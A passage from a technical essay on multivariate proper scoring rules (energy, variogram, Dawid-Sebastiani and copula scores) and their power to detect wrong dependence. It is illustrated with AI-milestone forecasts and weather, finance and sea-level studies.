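The energy score is strictly proper, and it stays finite when an outcome matches none of the draws. Critics usually complain that it reacts too weakly to errors about dependence, although Ziel and Berk dispute this based on their own simulations.

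The energy score also has no natural zero point for dependence. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), which discusses forecasts of whole time series, suggests that a good CRPS combined with a high energy score is a sign of wrong dependence, but it is hard to judge what counts as high. A more useful check is to remove the dependence from a forecast and score it again. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) does this for weather forecasts by setting the correlations to zero and leaving each marginal unchanged. With an ensemble, shuffling the draws of each quantity separately has much the same effect. Shuffling the common-driver forecast produces the independence forecast and raises the expected score from 0.509 to 0.561.

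### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill designed the variogram score to respond more strongly to dependence. Its name comes from geostatistics, where a variogram describes how much a quantity, such as the ore content of rock, differs between two places. The score compares the difference the forecaster expected between each pair of quantities with the difference that occurred:

$$\text{VS}_p(P, y) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} \left( E|X_i - X_j|^p - |y_i - y_j|^p \right)^2.$$

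The order $p$ is a positive number and the weights $w_{ij}$ cannot be negative. This version counts each pair once. Many papers sum over all $i$ and $j$, which doubles every score without changing any ranking.

For yes-or-no milestones, the difference is 1 if exactly one of the two occurs and 0 otherwise. Raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so $p$ has no effect. With equal weights, the variogram score is the sum of the Brier scores for questions of the form "will these two milestones turn out differently?" The common-driver forecaster gives each question a probability of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and the independence forecaster gives it 0.5.

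If all three milestones occur, no pair differs, and the common-driver forecaster scores $3 \times 0.18^2 = 0.097$. In a mixed pattern, two pairs differ and one agrees, so it scores $2 \times 0.82^2 + 0.18^2 = 1.377$.

| Outcome | True probability | Energy score, common driver | Energy score, independence | Variogram score, common driver | Variogram score, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three occur, or none does | 0.73 | 0.450 | 0.561 | 0.097 | 0.750 |
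| Any mixed pattern | 0.27 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 1.377 | 0.750 |
| Average | | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.443 | 0.750 |

The gap between the averages is much larger for the variogram score, but so is the variation from one outcome to the next. A large gap alone doesn't show that a score will identify the better forecaster sooner.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who is certain that the world is fast would give each milestone a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Any two milestones then turn out differently with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, exactly as in the correct forecast. This forecaster therefore gets the same variogram score as the common-driver forecaster on every outcome, even when none of the milestones occurs. A forecaster who is certain of a slow world would also get the same score. The energy score separates the fast-world forecaster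 from the common-driver forecaster. The fast-world forecaster averages 0.774, far worse than the independence forecaster.

The variogram score depends only on differences between quantities, so it cannot detect an error that shifts all of them equally. A forecaster whose predictions for five benchmarks are all ten points too low gets the same score as one who has them right. This is a serious weakness for AI forecasts, because a wrong view of the general pace of progress tends to produce errors of about this kind. The score is therefore useful for judging dependence, but only alongside a score for the marginals.

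The variogram score also doesn't isolate dependence completely. Suppose one forecaster gives two benchmarks normal distributions with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10 points each, and treats them as independent. Another uses the same centre, a standard deviation of 14.1 points and a correlation of 0.5. The second forecaster's extra uncertainty offsets the extra correlation, so the difference between the two benchmarks has a standard deviation of 14.1 points in both forecasts, and their variogram scores are always equal.

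For benchmark levels and revenues, the order $p$ matters. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that $p = 0.5$ makes the score most sensitive when two quantities are close together, while $p = 2$ makes it respond mainly to large differences. If one pair of benchmarks differs by 1 point and another by 16, raising these differences to the power $p$ gives 1 and 4 at $p = 0.5$, but 1 and 256 at $p = 2$. The score then squares the errors, so a few pairs with large differences can easily decide the result. The software page *variogram_score_multivariate* gives 0.5 as the default and describes low values as more robust to outliers.

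The weights set how much each pair counts towards the score. Meteorologists often give pairs of weather stations less weight the further apart they are, because distant stations are only weakly related and mostly add noise. AI milestones have no physical distance between them to base weights on. An organiser could put more weight on pairs that seem likely to share a cause, such as two coding benchmarks, but this builds the organiser's theory of AI progress into the score. Equal weights are easier to defend unless there is good evidence for other weights.

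### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

Philip Dawid and Paola Sebastiani proposed a family of scores in 1999 that use only the mean and covariance of a forecast. The most common member is

$$\text{DSS}(P, y) = \ln \det \Sigma + (y - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (y - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ lists the forecast means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. The first term penalises forecasts that are spread out. The second penalises outcomes far from the mean, and measures "far" relative to the forecast's own spread. If a forecaster expects two benchmarks to rise together, an outcome in which one is high and the other low costs more than one in which both are high.

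The score is equivalent to the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the forecast. The forecast doesn't have to be normal, but the score depends only on its mean and covariance. In the three-milestone example, each milestone has a variance of 0.25, and each pair has a covariance of $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$. The expected score is −2.38 for the common-driver forecaster and −1.16 for the independence forecaster. This score can be negative, and lower is still better.

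Another invented forecaster thinks it is impossible for exactly two of the three milestones to occur, and gives probability 0.41 to all three, 0.09 to each pattern with exactly one, and 0.32 to none. Each milestone still has a probability of 0.5, and each pair still occurs with probability 0.41. The means and covariances therefore match those of the correct forecast, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score cannot distinguish the two forecasts.

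| Forecaster | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common driver (correct) | 0.509 | 0.443 | −2.38 |
| Independence | 0.561 | 0.750 | −1.16 |
| Certain of a fast world | 0.774 | 0.443 | 6.44 |
| Never exactly two | 0.512 | 0.443 | −2.38 |

The "never exactly two" forecaster assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs 13.5% of the time. Two of the three scores cannot detect this error, and the energy score barely does. When exactly two milestones occur, the energy score is 0.694 for this forecaster and 0.668 for the common-driver forecaster, while the logarithmic score would impose an infinite penalty. The difference of 0.026 seems about right if the zero arose because a small ensemble happened to contain no such pattern, but much too small if the forecaster really meant "never".

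The Dawid–Sebastiani score also has a practical problem with rare milestones. To calculate it from an ensemble, an analyst estimates the covariance matrix from the draws and inverts it, which requires more draws than quantities and some variation in each quantity. A milestone with a probability of 1% will be absent from all 100 draws of an ensemble about 37% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the score can't be calculated. Benchmark levels and revenues seldom cause this problem.

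### Copula scores

Another approach is to score the marginals and the dependence separately. It relies on Abe Sklar's theorem that any joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, which is the joint distribution of the percentiles. If a draw's value for a benchmark is higher than 80% of the forecaster's draws for that benchmark, its percentile is 0.8. Replacing every value with its percentile removes units, centres and spreads, and leaves only the dependence between the quantities.

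Ziel and Berk combine the two parts by multiplication. Their marginal-copula score is

$$\text{MCS} = \left( \sum_i a_i\, \text{CRPS}_i \right) \times \text{CS},$$

where the $a_i$ are positive weights and CS is a score for the copula. For CS they consider the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores, all applied to percentiles. They prefer the energy score in principle because it is the only strictly proper one of these. They reject the Dawid–Sebastiani version for the product because it can be negative, and multiplying by a negative number would reward bad marginals.

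The combined score multiplies the CRPS by the copula score because only the CRPS has units. If the two were added, switching from billions of dollars to millions would make the CRPS 1,000 times larger and the copula score negligible. With multiplication, the switch makes every forecaster's combined score 1,000 times larger, so the ranking doesn't change.

Multiplying proper scores outcome by outcome does not generally give a proper score, although Ziel and Berk present their product as strictly proper. The simplest counterexample is the Brier score multiplied by itself. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.9 would get the best expected result by reporting about 0.68, because the fourth power penalizes large errors so heavily. The argument does work for the product of two averages, since if each average is positive and lowest for the honest forecast, so is their product. Ziel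 and Berk's own estimate includes a correction for the way the two scores vary together, which also suggests multiplying the averages. Anyone using the method should average each part over many forecasts before multiplying, or report the two parts side by side.

The percentile of the outcome is also hard to find. In theory it should come from the true marginal distribution, which nobody knows. Using the forecaster's own marginal is risky, because if the forecaster is far too uncertain, most outcomes will land near the middle of the forecast. Ziel and Berk warn that such a forecast can then get a better copula score than the correct one. They propose collecting the percentiles from $N$ forecasting occasions, ranking them, and replacing the percentile with rank $R$ by $(2R - 1)/2N$. This works for a weather office with hundreds of past days, but an annual AI survey has only one occasion per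 year. With $N = 1$, the formula gives 0.5 for every quantity whatever happened, so the outcome has no effect on the copula score.

Yes-or-no milestones cause a further problem, because Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous quantities. Two milestones from the example each have a probability of 0.5. For each, "does not occur" covers the percentiles from 0 to 0.5, and "occurs" covers those from 0.5 to 1. These ranges divide the square of possible percentile pairs into quarters. The forecast sets the probabilities of the quarters at 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, but not how the probability is distributed within each one. Spreading it evenly and concentrating it along a diagonal give different copulas for the same forecast.

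A copula score therefore has no single correct answer to reward, and Ziel and Berk accept that it is proper but not strictly proper in this case. Their rule of breaking ties at random also adds chance to the score, since a milestone that occurs could receive any of the tied ranks. The joint logarithmic score or the energy score is a better choice for sets of yes-or-no milestones. Copula scores suit benchmark levels and revenues if there are enough occasions to rank.

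### Units, scales and weights

In weather forecasting, quantities that are forecast together often share a unit. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) applies the energy score to surface winds and lists as an advantage that the score has the same unit as the wind. AI question sets mix percentages, dollars and hours, so a straight-line distance across them has no natural meaning.

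Three forecasts from the 2025 survey show how much this matters. Treat the medians as if the forecaster had been certain, so that the energy score is just the distance to the outcome. The error was 0.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, 20 points on Cybench and $14.4 billion on revenue. In points and billions, the score is

$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 20^2 + 14.4^2} = 24.7,$$

and Cybench contributes the most. If the organiser writes the benchmark results as fractions instead, the errors become 0.007, 0.2 and 14.4, and the score is 14.401. A forecaster with perfect benchmark forecasts would have scored 14.400. The badly missed Cybench forecast now counts for practically nothing, although nobody has changed a forecast.

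Waghmare and Ziegel call the energy score homogeneous, which means that multiplying every quantity by $c$ multiplies the score by $c^{\beta}$ and preserves all rankings. But changing one unit and not the others can change the rankings. This problem is worse for the variogram score, which subtracts one quantity from another, because a difference such as 82% minus $30.4 billion is meaningless.

The Dawid–Sebastiani and logarithmic scores avoid this problem because a change of unit adds the same constant to every forecaster's score. This is an advantage for mixed question sets when densities or covariances are available.

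For the other scores, the usual solution is to standardise each quantity by dividing it by a typical size of error. The variogram score also requires subtracting a typical value first, so that the differences are between comparable quantities. The organiser has to fix these numbers without using the individual forecast or the outcome, because using either would make the score improper.

Dividing the CRPS by the forecaster's own standard deviation rewards overly wide forecasts. If the truth follows a normal distribution and the forecaster reports that distribution correctly, the expected CRPS divided by the reported standard deviation is 0.56. Reporting a standard deviation ten times too large lowers the ratio to 0.24, a better score.

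Percentage errors, which divide the error by the outcome, reward low forecasts. A forecaster might think that revenue is equally likely to be $16 billion or $32 billion and have to name one number. Either answer has an expected error of $8 billion, but as a share of actual revenue, the expected error is 25% for the lower answer and 50% for the higher one.

The second mistake is an example of a general result. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper. The extreme case is evaluating forecasts only after a dramatic event has happened. If organisers scored the three-milestone forecasts only when all three milestones occurred, the best strategy would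 be to predict all three with certainty every time. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Reviews of who "saw it coming" after a surprising year in AI have the same flaw.

Pic and colleagues show that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper when the forecast and the outcome undergo the same transformation, provided that the transformation keeps different outcomes different. Logarithms and logits both meet this condition. With an ensemble, this means transforming every draw, not just the average.

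On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances. If revenue turns out to be $30.4 billion, a point forecast of half that amount and one of twice that amount have the same error. In dollars, the overestimate is off by twice as much as the underestimate. Logarithms suit quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue or the length of tasks that AI can complete. They also make the energy score the same whether revenue is measured in billions or millions, because changing the unit adds the same number to the draws and the outcome. The change still affects the variogram score if other quantities in the set keep their units, so that score also needs centring.

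Benchmark results cannot exceed 100%, and the logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, stretches the scale near both ends. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, and on the logit scale it is about as large a step as moving from 50% to 67%. The logit scale makes sense if the last few tasks are very hard, but it magnifies noise if they contain errors in the answer key. A result of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite logit, so the organiser has to set a cap in advance. *The Coupled Scaled Dirichlet Distribution* (2026) takes a similar approach with shares that sum to one, and transforms both simulated and observed shares before calculating energy and variogram scores.

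Even with sensible units, quantities that are harder to predict tend to dominate a total score. The expected CRPS of a correct normal forecast is 0.56 times its standard deviation, so a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points contributes ten times as much as one with a standard deviation of 2. David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, cited by Pic and colleagues, studied this effect and proposed scores that adjust for it. The effect isn't always a fault, since the most uncertain questions may be the ones people care about. But an organiser who adds up unadjusted scores gives those questions more weight, perhaps without noticing.

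### Building a score for a chosen feature

Choosing a scale is a simple use of a more general framework from Pic and colleagues, which has two rules. First, an organiser can apply any transformation to the forecast and the outcome, then use a proper score on the results. This procedure is proper, though usually not strictly proper if the transformation discards information. Second, a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative, and it is strictly proper for the joint forecast if at least one score with a positive weight is.

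The variogram score is built this way. It transforms each pair of quantities into their absolute difference, takes the squared error between the expected and observed differences, and adds up the errors over all pairs. Organisers can build other scores in the same way by choosing transformations that match what they want to know.

For the three milestones, an obvious feature to score is how many occur. The common-driver forecaster gives probabilities of 0.365, 0.135, 0.135 and 0.365 to zero, one, two and three milestones. The independence forecaster gives 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. The expected CRPS of the count is 0.714 for the common-driver forecaster and 0.829 for the independence forecaster. The forecaster who thinks that exactly two milestones can never occur gets 0.726, but had the same expected variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores as the correct forecaster. The forecaster who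 is certain of a fast world gets 1.201.

The count score is easy to explain and catches every mistake in the example, but it ignores which milestones occur. Swapping the forecasts for an easy milestone and a hard one would not change the score. Pic and colleagues accept such limits in exchange for a result that people can interpret. A better CRPS for the count means a better forecast of the count, whereas a better energy score means only that the forecast was closer overall.

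The same method works for events that depend on a whole trajectory. Allen, Bhend and colleagues study heat warnings in Switzerland. Persistent heat is more dangerous than a single hot day, and Pic and colleagues describe the warning levels as depending on temperatures over three consecutive days. *Foundation Model Forecasts* points out that dependence over time also matters for predicting whether a series will cross a threshold and how long it will stay there.

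The three-milestone numbers can illustrate this too, if each milestone is investment in AI growing by more than 10% in one of three successive quarters. The common-driver forecaster gives a probability of 0.365 to reaching all three milestones and 0.635 to reaching at least one. The independence forecaster gives 0.125 and 0.875. To score these forecasts from an ensemble, an analyst takes the share of simulated paths in which the event happens as its probability and applies the Brier score. The forecaster doesn't need to have thought of the event beforehand, so one ensemble can provide probabilities for many events.

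Transformations can also correct a penalty that seems unfair. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a lab will release a major model in the second quarter and not in the third, and another is certain that there will be no release in either. The release comes in the third quarter. Scored quarter by quarter, the first forecaster has a total Brier score of 2 and the other has 1, because the first is penalised both for predicting a release in the second quarter and for missing the one in the third. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. If the organiser asks instead whether a release occurs in either quarter, the first forecaster scores 0 and the other still scores 1. The wider window is only right if the exact quarter doesn't matter for the forecast's purpose.

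A score can also emphasise extreme outcomes without creating the forecaster's dilemma. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) takes a method that transforms values before scoring them and extends it to several quantities. For someone who cares only about benchmark results above 80%, the transformation would raise every lower value to 80%, in both the draws and the outcome, and leave the rest unchanged. Forecasts then score differently only if they assign different probabilities to results above 80%. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of such results still gets a worse score in the years when they don't occur, because every year is scored.

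If scores can be designed around any of a dozen features, almost any forecaster can find one on which they did best. Scheuerer and Hamill strongly recommend considering several scores before drawing conclusions, which is sensible for diagnosing a forecast's errors. A competition, however, needs a ranking that nobody can choose afterwards, so the organiser should name one main score, with its units and weights, before any question resolves. A reasonable choice for a mixed set of questions is the energy score on standardised quantities plus a score for one or two features that matter to the users, such as the number of milestones reached. The energy score keeps the total strictly proper, and the added scores make it respond to the errors that would harm users most.

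## Experiments on detecting a wrong view of dependence

A strictly proper score favours the correct joint forecast only on average, so when there are few outcomes, a wrong forecast can score better by chance. In the three-milestone example, the forecaster who assumes independence gets the better energy score whenever some milestones are reached and others are not, which happens 27% of the time.

Discrimination ability is how reliably a score distinguishes a right forecast from a wrong one, given a limited number of outcomes. Researchers usually measure it by simulation, because in a simulation they know which forecast is right. They have disagreed since 2013 about how well the energy score discriminates.

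### The dispute over the energy score

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, studied the simplest case with dependence, two quantities with a joint normal distribution. They simulated 1,000 outcomes and scored two forecasters on each. One reported the true distribution, and the other got either the mean, the variance or the correlation wrong. Pinson and Tastu then calculated the relative change, the percentage by which the error worsened the average energy score.

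Errors in the correlation hardly changed the score. In the most extreme case, the two quantities always take the same value and the forecaster treats them as independent. The correct forecast then has an average score of 0.80 standard deviations and the independent one 0.86, a difference of 7.4%. When the true correlation was 0.8, forecasting 0.4 raised the score by less than 2%. Adding more quantities made the error only slightly easier to detect, since the penalty for ignoring perfect correlation stayed below 15% even with 300. Overstating a correlation raised the score more steeply than understating it, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to stay close to independence.

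Errors in the mean had far larger effects, but the comparison was uneven because those errors were as large as about 15 standard deviations, and hardly any forecaster is that wrong.

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 as a more sensitive alternative and tested it on sets of 5 or 15 quantities with normal or Poisson distributions. According to Alexander and colleagues, the energy score was again only weakly sensitive to wrong dependence in these tests, and only the variogram score of order 0.5 ranked the forecasts correctly without difficulty.

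Ziel and Berk repeated the 2013 experiment and got the same small percentages for the energy score. But they argued that relative change is the wrong measure, because it depends on where a score has its zero. Adding 10 to everyone's energy score would shrink the 7.4% to almost nothing without changing the evidence. The size of the gap matters only relative to how much it varies from one outcome to the next.

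The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, makes this comparison. In its simplest form, for $N$ independent forecasting occasions, the test statistic is

$$t = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\bar d}{s_d},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between two forecasters' scores and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference. If the forecasters are equally good, a value beyond 2 in either direction is unlikely.

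In one of Ziel and Berk's cases, the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast was 0.3. The relative change in the score was 5% for the energy score, 25% for the variogram score and about 175% for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The three scores differed much less on the test statistic. With 512 occasions and a true correlation of zero, the statistic reached about 4 once the forecaster claimed a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 under the Dawid–Sebastiani score, 0.4 or −0.5 under the energy score, and 0.6 or −0.5 under the variogram score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score had an advantage here because the distributions were normal.

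Results for the energy-score version of Ziel and Berk's own marginal-copula score also support their objection. The score's relative change in the same case was 12%, more than twice that of the plain energy score, but its test statistics were generally lower.

They also adapted Scheuerer and Hamill's experiment so that every error worsened the expected logarithmic score by the same amount. The true correlation was 0.71, and the forecasts had a shifted mean, a wrong variance, or a correlation of 0 or 0.89. Over 256 occasions, the energy score's average statistic was between about 3 and 8 for all the errors, compared with 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score detected errors in variance and correlation well but failed to detect a shift in the mean.

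Ziel and Berk are right about the measure, but their results are less encouraging for anyone with few outcomes. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Statisticians usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. A statistic of 4 from 512 occasions implies that even a score that does well in this comparison needs about 200 occasions to detect, with that power, that a claimed correlation of 0.4 is really zero.

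### Tests on weather and financial data

Recent weather forecasts show the same contrast between percentages and test statistics. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) compared forecasts of wind speed at 129 German stations and temperature at 69. One method arranged the forecast values to follow patterns in past weather, and another used the same marginals but treated the stations as independent.

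| Effect of assuming independence | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed: score worsens by | 9% | 27% |
| Wind speed: test statistic | 103 | 42 |
| Temperature: score worsens by | 9% | 29% |
| Temperature: test statistic | 87 | 34 |

The variogram score showed larger percentage differences, but the energy score gave stronger evidence. The test statistics for both scores are very large for about 270 days of forecasts. For wind speed, the average gap in the energy score was about six times its day-to-day standard deviation, so a single day would usually have been enough to detect it. The 129 stations form thousands of pairs, so each day provides many checks on whether the weather at different stations varies together.

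Scoring only one important event can lose most of this evidence. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* gives an example from Korean weather stations, where removing the correlations worsened the joint logarithmic score by 2.3 to 4.6 per station. The study also scored forecasts of a combination of heat and dryness that occurred about 0.5% of the time. Replacing the correlations changed the Brier score for that event by between −4.2% and +0.7%, so the forecasts with the better joint score usually did slightly worse on it. An event's probability can depend heavily on the joint forecast even when the event is too rare to test that forecast well.

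Alexander and colleagues wanted a more realistic test than one with two normally distributed quantities. They fitted eight statistical models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. They treated each model in turn as the truth, generated 5,000 outcomes from it, and scored all eight models against those outcomes. They repeated this for dates spread over more than a decade.

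One of their measures was the error rate, which is how often a wrong model scores better than the true one on a single outcome. In the three-milestone example, it is 27% for each of the energy, variogram and logarithmic scores. In the financial simulations where one of the more elaborate models was the truth, the error rates were as follows.

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram, order 0.5 | 31–32% |
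| Variogram, order 1 | 39–42% |
| Energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, order 2 | 50–54% |

The variogram score of order 2 did no better than chance on a single outcome, but it looked the best by a wide margin when measured by a version of relative change. The eight models' average variogram score was 78 times the true model's, compared with 1.23 times for the energy score. A few huge values produced most of the 78-fold ratio. Alexander and colleagues concluded that a large relative difference is useless without a low error rate, which is close to Ziel and Berk's complaint.

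Alexander and colleagues found an advantage for the variogram score over the energy score mainly at order 0.5. At order 1, which Ziel and Berk used, the two scores had about the same error rate, so the studies disagree less about the energy score than they seem to.

The study also tests more than dependence, because most of the eight models differ in their marginals or in how much past data they use. Only one model allows correlations to change over time. Another is similar, with the same type of marginals but constant correlations. With 100 outcomes instead of 5,000, even the variogram scores of order 0.5 and 1 could still rank the wrong one of these two models higher.

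### Nineteen kinds of error

Marcotte and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. For each of 19 kinds of error, they set up a true distribution and a forecast that differed from it in one respect. They sized each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. All 19 errors are therefore equally detectable by the logarithmic score, the best available test, and the results show how much worse the other scores do.

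The number of quantities ranged from 16 to 4,096. The table gives each score's power with its best ensemble size, averaged over the numbers of quantities. Rows that cover two kinds of error give the range.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean, one quantity | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Wrong mean, all quantities | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
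| Spread too small or too large, one quantity | 0.40–0.67 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
| Spread too small or too large, all quantities | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Exponential distribution with too low or too high a mean, one quantity | 0.69–0.71 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.29–0.43 |
| The same, all quantities | 0.70–0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.35–0.81 |
| Skewness missed | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
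| Equal positive correlations missed | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Equal positive correlations wrongly assumed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Positive and negative correlations missed | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Positive and negative correlations wrongly assumed | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Correlations within pairs missed | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlations within pairs wrongly assumed | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
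| Two clusters of outcomes missed | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two clusters of outcomes wrongly assumed | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

A useless score would have a power of about 0.05, the false-alarm rate. The CRPS doesn't measure correlations, so its power of 0.08 is close to chance, probably raised a little by picking the best ensemble size. The energy and variogram scores are better at detecting missing correlations but still fail about three times in four. To match the logarithmic score, they would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes instead of 30.

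In most of these tests, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is the substitute that best detects wrong correlations. However, the true distributions in the correlation tests are all normal, which suits that score unusually well. It does no better than the other substitutes when outcomes fall into two clusters.

The clusters matter for AI forecasts because they resemble the fast and slow worlds of the three-milestone example. In the true distribution, the quantities tend to come out either all high or all low. The forecaster expects one smooth range of outcomes in between, with the correct means and correlations. None of the four scores detects this error more than 10% of the time. A forecaster who expects a moderate pace of AI progress, with some uncertainty around it, would therefore be hard to distinguish from one who expects either a breakthrough or a stall.

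The errors in this benchmark are deliberately subtle. The missed correlation was 0.21 with 16 quantities and about 0.001 with 4,096, compared with a correlation of 0.64 between two milestones in the three-milestone example. When Marcotte and colleagues increased the missed correlation with 16 quantities, every score except the CRPS reached full power, and the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores did so at smaller correlations than the energy score. So the low figures in the table don't mean that these scores fail to detect large errors.

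Marcotte and colleagues showed this with a test based on solar power. They fitted a forecasting model to data from a network of solar plants and treated the fitted model as the truth. The forecast covered 9,864 quantities, one for each plant and ten-minute period over twelve hours. They imagined an operator who must decide which plants to close for maintenance and how much electricity to promise, with a penalty for any shortfall. Then they introduced various errors into the forecast and calculated how much profit the operator would lose.

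Breaking all the correlations cost the operator 2.3% of profit. With 30 outcomes, the energy and variogram scores detected this practically every time, while the CRPS had a power of 0.05. Adding a small constant to every quantity cost 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this error, while the energy score had a power of at most 0.19 and the variogram score did no better than chance. An organiser who chose a score only for its sensitivity to dependence would have missed the costlier mistake.

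The success in detecting broken correlations extended only partly to other data. On air-pollution data, the energy score had a power of 0.34 and the variogram score had 0.30. On electricity data, they had 0.35 and 0.71. The logarithmic score almost always detected the error on both datasets. These figures are somewhat too high because the experiments reused the same simulated draws as outcomes and as forecasts, which leaves out some of the random variation.

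### Sea levels and the shuffling test

In all of these experiments, the researcher knows beforehand what is wrong with the forecast. In practice, a forecast may have better marginals than its rival but worse dependence, and a single total score can hide this.

Howard and Barnes (2026) found such a case in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* They trained an AI model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. The model produced 500-member ensembles for each of 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025. Howard and Barnes compared these ensembles with climatology, here 500 draws from past sea levels at the same time of year.

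The AI forecasts had better CRPS values than climatology at every station and every lead time. Their energy scores were better at short lead times and not significantly different at eight and twelve weeks. Their variogram scores of order 0.5 were worse than climatology's at every lead time. Someone who looked only at the CRPS and the energy score would have thought that the forecasts were at least as good as climatology.

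To find out how much the links between stations contributed, Howard and Barnes used a shuffling test. It has four steps:

1. Score the original ensemble.
2. At each station separately, put the 500 forecast values in a random order. Each station keeps exactly the same values, so its marginal forecast does not change, but a high value at Boston no longer belongs to the same ensemble member as a high value at New York.
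3. Score the shuffled ensemble. The difference between the two scores is the contribution of dependence.
4. Do the same for climatology, to see whether the forecast's links are worth more than those in historical data.

Dependence made a statistically significant but small contribution to the AI model's energy score, only slightly larger than its contribution to climatology's. For the variogram score, the contribution was large, and clearly larger than for climatology. Shuffling made the AI model's forecasts worse, so the model had learned something about how sea levels move together. But even without shuffling, its variogram score was worse than climatology's.

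Howard and Barnes attribute this to the model's joint structure. The largest deficit was for the gauges at Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98, and the researchers suspect that the model exaggerated this already strong link. Their explanation is plausible, but a bad variogram score does not by itself prove that the dependence is wrong, because errors in the marginals can also worsen the score.

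This case is compatible with Ziel and Berk's defence of the energy score. They found that the score can detect wrong dependence when nothing else is wrong. At the tide gauges, the marginals were better than climatology's, and this gain offset the poor joint structure in the total score. An organiser can avoid the problem by publishing the shuffled ensemble's score next to the original ensemble's score.

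More training data did not fix the problem. Howard and Barnes repeated the experiment on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 40 variables, using training records equivalent to 0.7 to 170 years. For forecasts five and ten days ahead, skill measured by the variogram score stayed below skill measured by the CRPS at every record length. A simple linear model had the same weakness.

Skill on two different scores is hard to compare, so they also ran ensembles with the true equations and slightly different starting points. With a similar spread, the variogram skill of these ensembles was 0.91 times their CRPS skill. The ratio was 0.75 for the AI model that produced whole ensembles, and between 0.42 and 0.58 for an AI model that made one forecast from each starting point. The weakness therefore seems to come from learning the system from data, at least in this toy atmosphere.

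The test is just as easy to apply to simulated trajectories of AI progress, with milestones in place of stations. If a shuffled ensemble scores as well as the original, there is no evidence that the forecaster's view of dependence improved the forecast.

### How many histories the three-milestone example needs

The three-milestone example is small enough to calculate exactly how much evidence each score provides. Ignoring dependence worsens the expected energy score by 10%, the expected logarithmic score by 32% and the expected variogram score by 69%. The variogram score would be by far the best at detecting a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence, if judged by relative change.

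The gap in each score, counted as positive when the common-driver forecaster does better, takes only two values.

| Score | Gap if all or none occur (73%) | Gap if they split (27%) | Average gap | Standard deviation | Average divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.111 | −0.107 | 0.052 | 0.097 | 0.54 |
| Logarithmic | 1.072 | −1.022 | 0.506 | 0.929 | 0.54 |
| Variogram | 0.653 | −0.627 | 0.307 | 0.568 | 0.54 |

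The last column is almost the same for all three scores. Each score rewards the common-driver forecaster when the milestones agree and penalises that forecaster by nearly the same amount when they split. Adding up any of these scores over many histories therefore amounts to counting how often the milestones agree. The variogram score has a larger gap only because its values vary more.

Marcotte and colleagues' method turns this ratio into a number of histories. With $n$ independent histories, the average gap has a standard deviation of $s_d/\sqrt{n}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an average at least 1.645 of these standard deviations above zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true average has to lie another 0.842 above that, so

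$$\sqrt{n} \times 0.54 = 1.645 + 0.842, \qquad n \approx 21.$$

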